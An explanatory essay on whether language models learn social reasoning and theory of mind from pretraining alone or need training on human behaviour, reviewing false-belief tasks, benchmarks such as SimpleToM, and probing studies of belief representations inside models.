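# Do language models learn social reasoning from pretraining alone, or should they be trained to predict human behaviour?

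## The dispute and the basic ideas behind it

Social reasoning is the ability to work out what other people believe, want, feel or intend, and what they will therefore say or do. Psychologists often test it with a story like this one. Maxi puts a bar of chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Maxi comes home hungry. The psychologists then ask where Maxi thinks the chocolate is and what he will do.

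Most adults immediately answer that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. They can just as easily predict that he will open that cupboard first. But the story does not determine what he will do when he finds it empty. He may try the green cupboard or shout for his mother, and the best anyone can do is give each possibility a probability. Mental-state attribution means saying what a person believes, wants or feels, while behaviour prediction means assigning probabilities to what a person or group will say or choose next.

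Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. Some researchers hold that this training alone teaches a model to reason about people's beliefs, aims and likely actions. Others find the resulting ability too unreliable and want to train models further on records of what people said or chose.

### How developers train a language model

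A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token $x_i$, given the tokens before it. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

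A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training runs the model on a passage, measures how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that those tokens would have received more. Suppose the passage is Maxi's story and the text so far ends "Maxi comes home and opens the". A model that links the chocolate to the last cupboard mentioned will favour "green". The next word in the story is "blue", so the update shifts the weights towards anything that would have favoured "blue". That could be keeping track of what Maxi saw, or a crude rule that stories of this kind end at the first cupboard. Much of the dispute is about which of these a model learns.

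The score in this procedure is the log-probability: the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two models that read the same sentence might score as follows:

- probability 0.50 for "blue": ln 0.50 = −0.69
- probability 0.05 for "blue": ln 0.05 = −3.00

A log-probability closer to zero is better. Log-probabilities are added up along a passage, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the training objective as the average of the sum $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the whole collection of texts, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts the weights to make this average as large as possible.

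A model that predicts people gets the best average log-probability when its probabilities match how often people do each thing. Suppose 70% of children in Maxi's position would shout for their mother and 30% would not. A model that gives shouting a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 on average, while a model that gives it 0.99 scores −1.39. Both models rank shouting as more likely, so a test that only checks whether a model's top answer is the common one would score them equally.

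Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives figures for a current family of open models. The largest, with about 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Four of the five smaller ones were pretrained on about 22 trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If asked where Maxi will look, it may answer, or it may write another question, as if continuing an exercise sheet.

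Post-training is the work done after pretraining to make a base model follow instructions, suit users' preferences or reason at length. The result is called a post-trained model. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example inputs paired with the outputs the developers want. It keeps the pretraining objective and changes only the examples, as *Controllable AI* (2026) notes. *Controllable AI* also holds that supervised fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. If this general claim also holds for training on human behaviour, then some of the social reasoning that such training seems to teach was already in the base model.

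In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to score higher. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid. The model isn't trained to match human-written text, so nothing in the procedure itself keeps its probabilities close to what people would write. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains and then merged the results. The domains were search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain), and none of them rewards the model for predicting what a person would say.

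Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is text in which a model reasons before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models to produce these reasoning steps, which require more computation each time someone uses the model. For Maxi's story, a model might write out who was in the kitchen when the chocolate was moved.

### Where the false-belief task comes from

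The question of how to test for an understanding of other minds began with a chimpanzee. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour, so prediction was part of the idea from the start.

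Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one showing a solution. In the first test she chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the person had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the person, but they also considered other explanations. She might have completed a familiar sequence by association, or chosen what she would have done in the person's place. The association explanation applies at least as strongly to language models, because they are trained on far more sequences than Sarah had seen.

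The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators pointed out a further difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) illustrate in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If the chocolate is in the basket and someone is looking for food, an observer can expect that person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what the person believes. Predicting from where the object is and predicting from where the person thinks it is give different answers only when the person's belief is false.

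Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983. Each child followed a story in which a character put an object in one place, and someone moved it to another while the character was away. The child then had to point to where the character would look. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints the abstract of the paper, with the share of children who answered correctly in both of two such stories:

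| Age | Correct in both stories |
|---|---|
| 3–4 years | 0% |
| 4–6 years | 57% |
| 6–9 years | 86% |

Forgetting explains little of this, since 4–6-year-olds who went wrong had failed to remember the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Wimmer and Perner also continued the stories by having the character want either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had got the belief right also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place, where he believed the object was, and the rival to the new one, where it actually was. Predicting what someone will say from their belief and aim is closer to behaviour prediction, in the full sense, than pointing at a cupboard is.

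Later researchers mostly used a simpler version in which Sally leaves her chocolate in a basket and Anne moves it to a box. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of this and related tasks. Up to about 41 months, children did worse than chance because they tended to name the place where the object really was. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months. It made no significant difference whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what the character thought, so for children the belief question and the narrow form of the action question are about equally hard.

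Language models' answers to false-belief stories can depend heavily on how the test is worded. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 192 versions of the task. Some versions ended with "X thinks the book is in the" and others with "X goes to get the book from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. At the end of its pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a fully open model, was right on 94% of the false-belief stories with "thinks" and 54% with "goes to get". In control stories, where the character watched the move and so had a true belief, it was right on 19% with "thinks" and 90% with "goes to get". The word "thinks" seems to make the model favour the old location whether or not the character saw the object move, so a high score on false-belief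 stories alone is weak evidence that a model tracks what characters believe. OLMo 2 is far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and its results may not carry over to them.

A negotiation study offers a second hint that inferring what people want and predicting what they will do are separable skills. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model, before the paper's new training, was relatively good at inferring the other side's preferences and weakest at predicting what that side would do next.

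Bloom and German also doubted the task, because a child needs attention, memory and a good grasp of the question to pass it, and because children who fail it may still reason about minds in other ways. Bloom and German cite a study in which two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had not seen where it went. With language models, the worry is mostly that a model can pass without reasoning about minds, because the form of the story is so well known.

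### The two positions

Andreas starts from the fact that people wrote most of the text on the web, each with a particular state of mind and goal. The model receives only the text, but an author's beliefs and aims constrain what comes later in a document, so inferring them helps the model predict it. Andreas claims that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of an author and of the people the text mentions, and that these representations influence what the models write. Andreas does not claim that models are human-like in general, and treats their incoherent outputs as failures of this inference.

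Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, cite Andreas and accept that a capacity for social reasoning might emerge through pretraining alone. They object that this capacity is inconsistent, because models show human-like patterns on some tasks and then fail when someone changes the task in a trivial way. They propose behaviour training, which is further training of a model on records of what people said or chose, with the human response as the target. In their experiment, supervised fine-tuning on recorded conversations raised a 3-billion-parameter model's mean log-probability for the real next reply from −3.56 to −1.72. A model can improve that much partly by picking up the style of one collection of dialogues, so this gain alone does not establish better social reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues write only that explicit training "might" lead to better capabilities.

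Both sides assume that a model must infer something about people's minds to predict their behaviour well. Pretraining already trains a model to predict human behaviour, because writing is something people do. The two sides therefore disagree about which behaviour a model should predict, from which data and with which objective.

Writing is an unrepresentative sample of human behaviour. People write about what they find worth telling, often with time to revise. A sentence about Maxi records what its author made him do, and a real child might act differently. Much of what people say aloud, buy or answer in surveys never appears online with the circumstances that led to it. This is the best reason to expect that training on behaviour would teach models something that more web text would not.

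About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens for K2-Horizon are synthetic, meaning that software generated them, so a model that learns to predict those tokens is not directly predicting a person. Behaviour training can also use data about groups instead of records of individuals. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) describes training a model on prediction market prices, which reflect how a crowd of traders reacts to the news.

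Supervised fine-tuning on human replies has the same objective as pretraining, so one could fairly call it more pretraining on narrower data. Reinforcement learning against a score from another model has a different objective, and when Gandhi and colleagues tried it, the model assigned lower probability to the real human replies. They also concede that reinforcement learning can only amplify ways of reasoning for which a model already has some capacity, so the relevant data may have to come earlier, during pretraining or soon after it.

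## What "social reasoning" and "from pretraining alone" can mean

Researchers use "social reasoning" for at least three abilities: identifying what a person believes or wants, predicting what that person will do, and predicting how responses will vary across a population. A model can have any one of these without the others, so whether pretraining is enough depends on which one is meant. "From pretraining alone" is also ambiguous. It can mean that today's base models already show an ability, or only that a larger one would.

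### Three abilities that come apart

Suppose a supermarket shopper called Mary carries a can of crisps to the till, and the can has mould inside. Attributing a mental state to Mary would be saying that she doesn't know about the mould, while predicting her action would be saying that she will pay. A population forecast might be that 90 of every 100 shoppers who pick up such a can buy it and 10 put it back because of the price.

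A model may say that Mary is unaware of the mould and still expect her to complain about it. Without estimating what she knows, it may also predict that she will pay, since people who carry things to a till usually do. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the second case. OpenJev-0.6B, a small model that picks from a list of options, was right on 3.7% of questions about what characters in stories like Mary's knew, and on 83.5% of questions about their actions. But the correct answer to every knowledge question was "no", so the model may simply have favoured "yes".

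Matching a population's behaviour requires even less social reasoning. A table of last year's poll results would come close to this year's percentages without modelling anyone's mind. Good guesses about individuals can also misrepresent the group. A model that predicts shouting for every child in Maxi's position may be right about most of them, but it wrongly implies that all of them shout.

Reasoning correctly about a character's belief can even make a model a worse match for people. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked adults how likely a character was to look in various containers for an object that someone had moved while she was away. Adults who knew where the object was tended to overestimate the chance that she would look there, an error known as the curse of knowledge. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a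 version of this experiment with OpenAI's models. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the real location. GPT-5 reasoned well about the character, but a researcher who used it in place of Birch and Bloom's adults would have missed the curse of knowledge.

### Matching people's answers and matching how people reach them

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes mental-state attribution in a human observer as a function $f(A) = M$, which takes a person's observed actions $A$ and returns mental states $M$. A model computes some function $f'$ and returns $M'$. A researcher who says that a model "has" theory of mind may mean only that $M' = M$, so the model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that $f' = f$, so the model reaches those answers by the same computation.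 The strongest claim adds that this computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer the likely cause of an observed action.

Hu and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate the difference between matching answers and matching computation. Someone who looks up 12 × 13 in a table gets 156, and so does someone who multiplies, but only the person who multiplies can go beyond the table. If developers keep training a model on the test items it fails, they are extending the table. The model's score rises while its method stays the same, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" the test. In their view, most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models shows matching answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from altered tasks meant to expose a different computation. Both bodies of evidence can be correct, because a model can reach the same answers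 by a different computation.

Some tests hardly require the computation. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that a model can score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental regularities in the data. Hu and colleagues give the example of Anne, who leaves her fork in the kitchen and does not see Sally move it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look for it in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

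Failing a test also doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks social reasoning. In one well-known altered story, popcorn is in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate". Models that had passed the original version still predicted that a character who reads the label will expect chocolate. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on such altered stories, though the drop is smaller than it was for the models, and that a model might fail because it cannot work out what transparency implies.

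The distinction matters here because behaviour training rewards a model for matching human answers. That may be enough for forecasting sales of a familiar product. The computation matters more when circumstances change, because a lookup table has no entry for a new case. Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation, but psychologists have not settled which computation people use. Some think that observers simulate the other person's decision using their own decision-making, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Experimenters can therefore rarely check whether $f' = f$, and have to look at how coherent a model's answers are across situations.

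### The Yale test of GPT-4o

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) at Yale University did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and allow that a language model's version might differ from the human one. It should still be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict behaviour. It should also be abstract enough to apply in a different setting, and consistent, so that the mental states it infers from actions agree with the actions it predicts from mental states.

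They began with a simple world in which a character, Jason, stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes or dislikes each fruit but never dislikes both. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 situations. For each one, they recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to "box" and "basket".

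A rational Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes, so "box" is the right prediction 85% of the time. GPT-4o still looked coherent on this test, because it agreed better with a rule-based model that used beliefs, desires and costs than with a rule that always chose the box.

The researchers then moved every situation to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each lasts 120 minutes, and action and romance replace apples and oranges. If GPT-4o used one causal model for both worlds, its probabilities in one should predict its probabilities in the other almost perfectly, but the correlation was 0.48. It was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred what the character believed from the act, only 0.18 when it inferred what the character wanted, and 0.39 when it had to infer both at once.

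The last test checked whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states were consistent with its predictions of actions. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason, who dislikes oranges, will cross the room if he believes the box holds only oranges. If it is then told that he dislikes oranges and crossed the room, it should give that belief a high probability. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. They also used a more lenient check, which tested only whether GPT-4o would predict the action it had just explained when given the mental state it had inferred. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both worlds.

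This is good evidence that GPT-4o's predictions of acts and its inferences about minds did not come from a single model. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o differs from people in this respect, because the paper sets the standard at near-perfect correlation and does not report how consistent people are. The two worlds also differ in more than wording, since waiting an hour and a half for a film is a greater burden than walking 50 steps. Even a consistent reasoner might therefore give somewhat different probabilities.

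The tests date from November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly because, they argued, language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical patterns. They left open whether larger models would develop a theory of mind. GPT-4o is also post-trained, so its failures do not show what its base model could do.

### SimpleToM: knowing what Mary knows

Mary and her mouldy crisps come from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, set in shops, hospitals, offices and the like, and the researchers kept those that three human annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can look into a closed can. Each story comes with three questions,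 and guessing would get half of them right:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid. Was that reasonable?

Later versions of the paper added newer models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Awareness | Next act | Judgment of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
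| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean a model is making a systematic error, probably by answering as if the character had all the information the model was given. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because helping would risk a bite. The judgments are harder to interpret than the predictions, since a model may call Mary's purchase unreasonable only because mouldy crisps are a bad buy.

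A model that knows Mary is unaware may fail to use this because it doesn't realise that her knowledge is relevant. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide the task into two steps. The first is deciding whether to model somebody's mind, and how deeply, and the second is working out what is in it. They argue that most benchmarks test only the second step, because their questions make it obvious that beliefs matter. SimpleToM's awareness question also makes this obvious, but its question about what Mary will do next leaves the model to recognise that her knowledge matters.

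Reminders help a great deal, which fits this explanation. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the next act rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. Chung and colleagues separated the effects of the question and the answer in tests on Jev, a commercial model that also picks from a list of options. Adding only the question raised its accuracy on the next act from 65.0% to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer as well raised it to 88.5%. Replacing that answer with a fixed "no" gave the same accuracy, so most of the gain came from mentioning awareness.

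The gap persists in some 2026 models. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort on a subset of SimpleToM, and it got 87.2% of the awareness questions right but only 31.0% of the questions about acts and judgments combined. DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning, got 90.2% and 55.4%. GPT-5's two scores in the table average 52%, so these newer models are not clearly better. But both ran with little or no reasoning, and Chung and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do much better.

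### Four claims about pretraining

The models tested in SimpleToM had all been post-trained, so their errors could come from pretraining, post-training or how the researchers asked the questions. How such a result bears on pretraining depends on which of several claims is being tested.

The most direct claim is that base models already show social reasoning. It would be refuted if base models failed tests they can take by continuing a text, and if they failed across different wordings. Passing is convincing only with controls, such as the true-belief stories that cast doubt on OLMo 2's high score.

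A weaker claim is that the ability is present after pretraining but has to be elicited, for instance with a prompt, a few examples or a little training. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tries to distinguish this latent ability from a real lack of capacity in three post-trained models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, a reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting the next action from 28.9% to 63.2%. Solved examples in the prompt raised it to 66.0%, but the model's accuracy at judging actions fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

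These gains show that the usual way of testing understates what the model can do with help, but not that the model already had everything it needed, because the help may have supplied some of it. Saxena and colleagues tested Llama on stories about nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks. A few steps of training on solved questions raised Llama's score from 41.4% to 54.4%, while the same amount of training on the stories alone left it at 41.4%. The improvement therefore depended on seeing answers, but it could be either recovery, in which training brings back or draws out something the model had, or acquisition, in which training teaches something new.

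The claim about eliciting is also hard to refute, because another prompt might work where earlier ones failed. Saxena and colleagues accept that persistent errors show only the limits of the methods they tried. Supporters of the claim would need to say in advance what counts as eliciting. They could reasonably limit it to help that contains no information about how people behave. If such help achieved nothing, while records of human responses improved predictions and more records improved them further, the better explanation would be that the model had learned something new from the records.

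Others say that the ability would appear with enough scale. No result could refute this claim unless they specify a model size, because a larger model is always possible. If they do, a series of base models trained in the same way could refute it, provided that the models' predictions of people stopped improving well short of the target while their predictions of text kept improving.

Progress across released models is poor evidence either way. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a strict test of belief tracking, in which a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every version of a question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. People score 87.5, and several newer models have passed 60, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But these newer models differ from GPT-4 in their data, post-training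 and use of reasoning, so nobody can attribute the improvement to larger pretraining alone.

The claim that most directly opposes behaviour training is that it adds nothing beyond what pretraining provides. Refuting this would take evidence that a behaviour-trained model predicts how new people behave in new situations better than the same base model does after good prompting and an equal amount of further training on ordinary text. The gain Gandhi and colleagues found on recorded conversations does not meet this standard, and it may be partly a matter of style.

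This last claim can be false even if base models are already good. If a base model predicts 80% of choices correctly, behaviour training might still raise its accuracy to 90%. The answer may also differ between abilities. Pretraining might be enough for naming beliefs but still leave a model poor at estimating what share of shoppers will put the can back.

### Three senses of "future" behaviour

Advocates of behaviour training often speak of predicting what people will do, which can also mean several things. The easiest to test is predicting the next turn in an old transcript. A researcher hides a person's reply and asks the model for it, as Gandhi and colleagues did. *DialToM* (2026), a similar benchmark, tests how well 14 models with 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters use speakers' mental states to forecast how dialogues develop. Because the reply already exists, the model may have seen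 it during pretraining if the transcript was online. Even if not, it has probably seen many similar ones.

A harder task is to predict how people respond to a condition absent from the training data. A shop's records may show what customers buy at the usual prices, while the manager wants to know what they would do if the price of crisps doubled. A model can fit the records closely and still get this wrong, because it can fit them without separating the effect of price from the effects of whatever changed along with it. Hu and colleagues describe a benchmark called AGENT that tests a simple form of this generalisation. A model may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going around a pit, and then be tested on a scene in which the figure can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. The Yale film festival example tests something similar, though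 GPT-4o received no special training on the boxes and baskets first.

"Future" can also mean events after the model's data were collected. A model cannot have memorised the outcome of an election held after that point, so testing it on such events protects well against leaked answers. But later events may still closely resemble earlier ones. People will buy mostly the same things next week as they did this week, and a model could predict that from their past purchases alone. Conversely, an unpublished experiment from 1990 might put people in a situation unlike anything in the training data. The model may also lack news that affects how people respond to later events. If it wrongly predicts how customers react to a bank's collapse, it may have misjudged them, or it may not have known that the government had already guaranteed their deposits.

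## The argument that predicting text requires modelling its authors

The argument by Andreas that text alone can teach a model something about its authors' minds has four premises:

1. People who write have beliefs and desires.
2. These lead them to form intentions, such as the intention to tell someone something.
3. Their intentions shape what they write.
4. A model that infers an author's beliefs, desires and intentions from the start of a text can predict the rest better, so training on prediction rewards making these inferences.

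Andreas writes the first three premises as a generative model, meaning a procedure that would produce text at random. With $B$ for beliefs, $D$ for desires, $I$ for an intention and $U$ for an utterance, the procedure is:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot,\cdot), \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the item on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right. A person with certain beliefs and desires comes out of the population, forms an intention that fits them, and writes something that fits the intention. The language model only ever sees $U$. What it has to learn is the distribution that remains after adding up over everything hidden:

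$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p_{\text{agent}}(B,D)\; p_{\text{intention}}(I \mid B,D)\; p_{\text{utterance}}(U \mid I)$$

The beginning of a text is evidence about its author, and the author affects how the text continues. This is a reason to expect a model that learns $p(U)$ to represent $B$, $D$ or $I$, though it could in principle learn $p(U)$ without them. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so training data contains few such sentences and a model cannot recall how they end. To continue plausibly, it has to estimate what else a person with this belief would believe.

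Andreas claims that real models sometimes infer such states and that the inferred states cause what the models write. To test the first claim, a researcher has to find such a state inside a model. Testing the second also requires changing the state to see whether the output changes.

### A toy encyclopedia

Andreas tested both claims in an invented world with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, such as "cats are mammals". B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles in an encyclopedia, and each article lists ten propositions that its author believes.

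Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, none labelled with its author's type, and trained a small neural network to predict them. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. This summary, called the hidden state, was a list of 512 numbers.

To look for the author inside the network, Andreas trained a simple linear classifier to name the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token. It was right on 98% of new articles. To judge how good this is, suppose that the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, that every proposition is an independent and uniform draw, and that each takes up one token. An ideal reader who has seen five propositions would then reason as follows:

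- If the five include propositions from both sets, the author must be O-type.
- If all five come from set A, the author is either A-type or an O-type author who happened to pick five from A. An A-type author always produces such a run, and an O-type author does so with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. The odds are 32 to 1 for A-type. The same goes for set B.

The ideal reader therefore goes wrong only when an O-type author starts with five propositions from the same set. This happens in $2 \times 1/32 = 1/16$ of O-type articles, which are a third of the total, so the reader's accuracy is

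$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{47}{48} \approx 98\%$$

On these assumptions, the network's hidden state held almost everything that anyone could have known about the author by that point.

To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to its average over A-type articles and had it generate text. It produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Without this change, only 31% of its articles were consistent with an A-type author, so the state influenced the output.

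This world suits the argument unusually well because every token depends on the author's beliefs, authors write down exactly what they believe, and there are only three types of author. Real text differs in all three respects.

### Attitudes, facts and goals in real text

Product reviews are perhaps the closest real equivalent, since thousands of people disagree about the same products but each review is mostly consistent. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), so it was a base model in the sense used here.

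One of the 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Using that unit alone, Radford and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, and using all the units raised this only to 92.88%. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated reviews to match, though some of the negative ones still contained a kind sentence. Both of Andreas's claims therefore hold for this one attitude.

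The network seems to have learned little beyond what helped it predict its training text. On reviews of local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suggest this is partly because such reviews depend on things like hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews don't discuss.

Andreas also describes a 2021 study with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye, in which two pretrained models read text adventures and laboratory instructions. The researchers used a linear classifier to identify the state of objects from the models' internal representations, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a full beaker to make it empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that a model can keep track of a situation, but the tasks didn't require it to tell one person's view of the situation from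 another's.

The evidence on desires is weaker and comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The models were clearly adapting to the kind of author the prompt implied. But a new prompt changes many things inside a model at once, so the comparison does not isolate a representation of what the author wants.

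### Beliefs inside larger models

Current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, and these lists make up the model's internal state. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a belief from these numbers. They can also copy some of the numbers from one text into the model's processing of another and see whether the answer changes.

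*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies the second method to three post-trained models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In the stories it uses, two people work in a busy restaurant. One fills a container with beer, the other fills another container with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the right answer to a question about one person's belief was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, the researchers wrote a matching story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned.

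They then copied the internal state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. In the 70-billion-parameter model, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the copied state must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. When a story says that one character can see the other, another lookback adds the second character's actions to the first character's beliefs.

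They also suggest why training on text would produce such a mechanism. The part of a story that a model has already processed doesn't determine what it will have to predict later, so labelling the important facts and fetching them when needed takes less computation than working out every possible answer in advance. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and experiments on post-trained models cannot show whether the lookbacks arose in pretraining.

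A representation can exist without being strong enough to produce the right answer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave two post-trained models stories about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk that a coworker swaps for almond milk. Most heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct carried no readable information about what Noor believed, but probes on a group in the middle layers could tell with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then pushed the outputs of the most informative heads in the direction that, according to the probes, meant "true for Noor and false in reality":

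| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Random pushes made almost no difference to Mistral's scores. The last column matters most, because a model that simply gives the outdated answer more often will gain on false-belief stories and lose on true-belief ones. Mistral improved on this measure but DeepSeek did not, so the intervention seems mainly to have shifted which answer DeepSeek tended to give.

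Both of these studies used post-trained models, so they provide little evidence about pretraining alone. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed 12 models from two families, including base models. In all of them, probes could detect the true state of affairs in the first layers, but the character's belief only became detectable in the middle layers. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning helped most with smaller models. Changing the prompt without changing its meaning could make the probes less accurate. Base models therefore already contain some information about characters' beliefs, though it is fragile.

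*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides the best evidence on how base models use this information. The models read simple texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". With a few solved examples in the prompt, base versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B correctly answered at least 90% of the belief questions and 97% of the reality questions.

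Steele and colleagues found that two separate parts of the models' internal state, the slot and the router, control the answer. The slot holds a colour and works the same way whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is true. The router acts at the end of the question and selects which colour to report. If the question is just "The cup is", the models usually answer "red". When the researchers replaced the router's state with one from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the answer changed to "blue" every time, and never to the colour in the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

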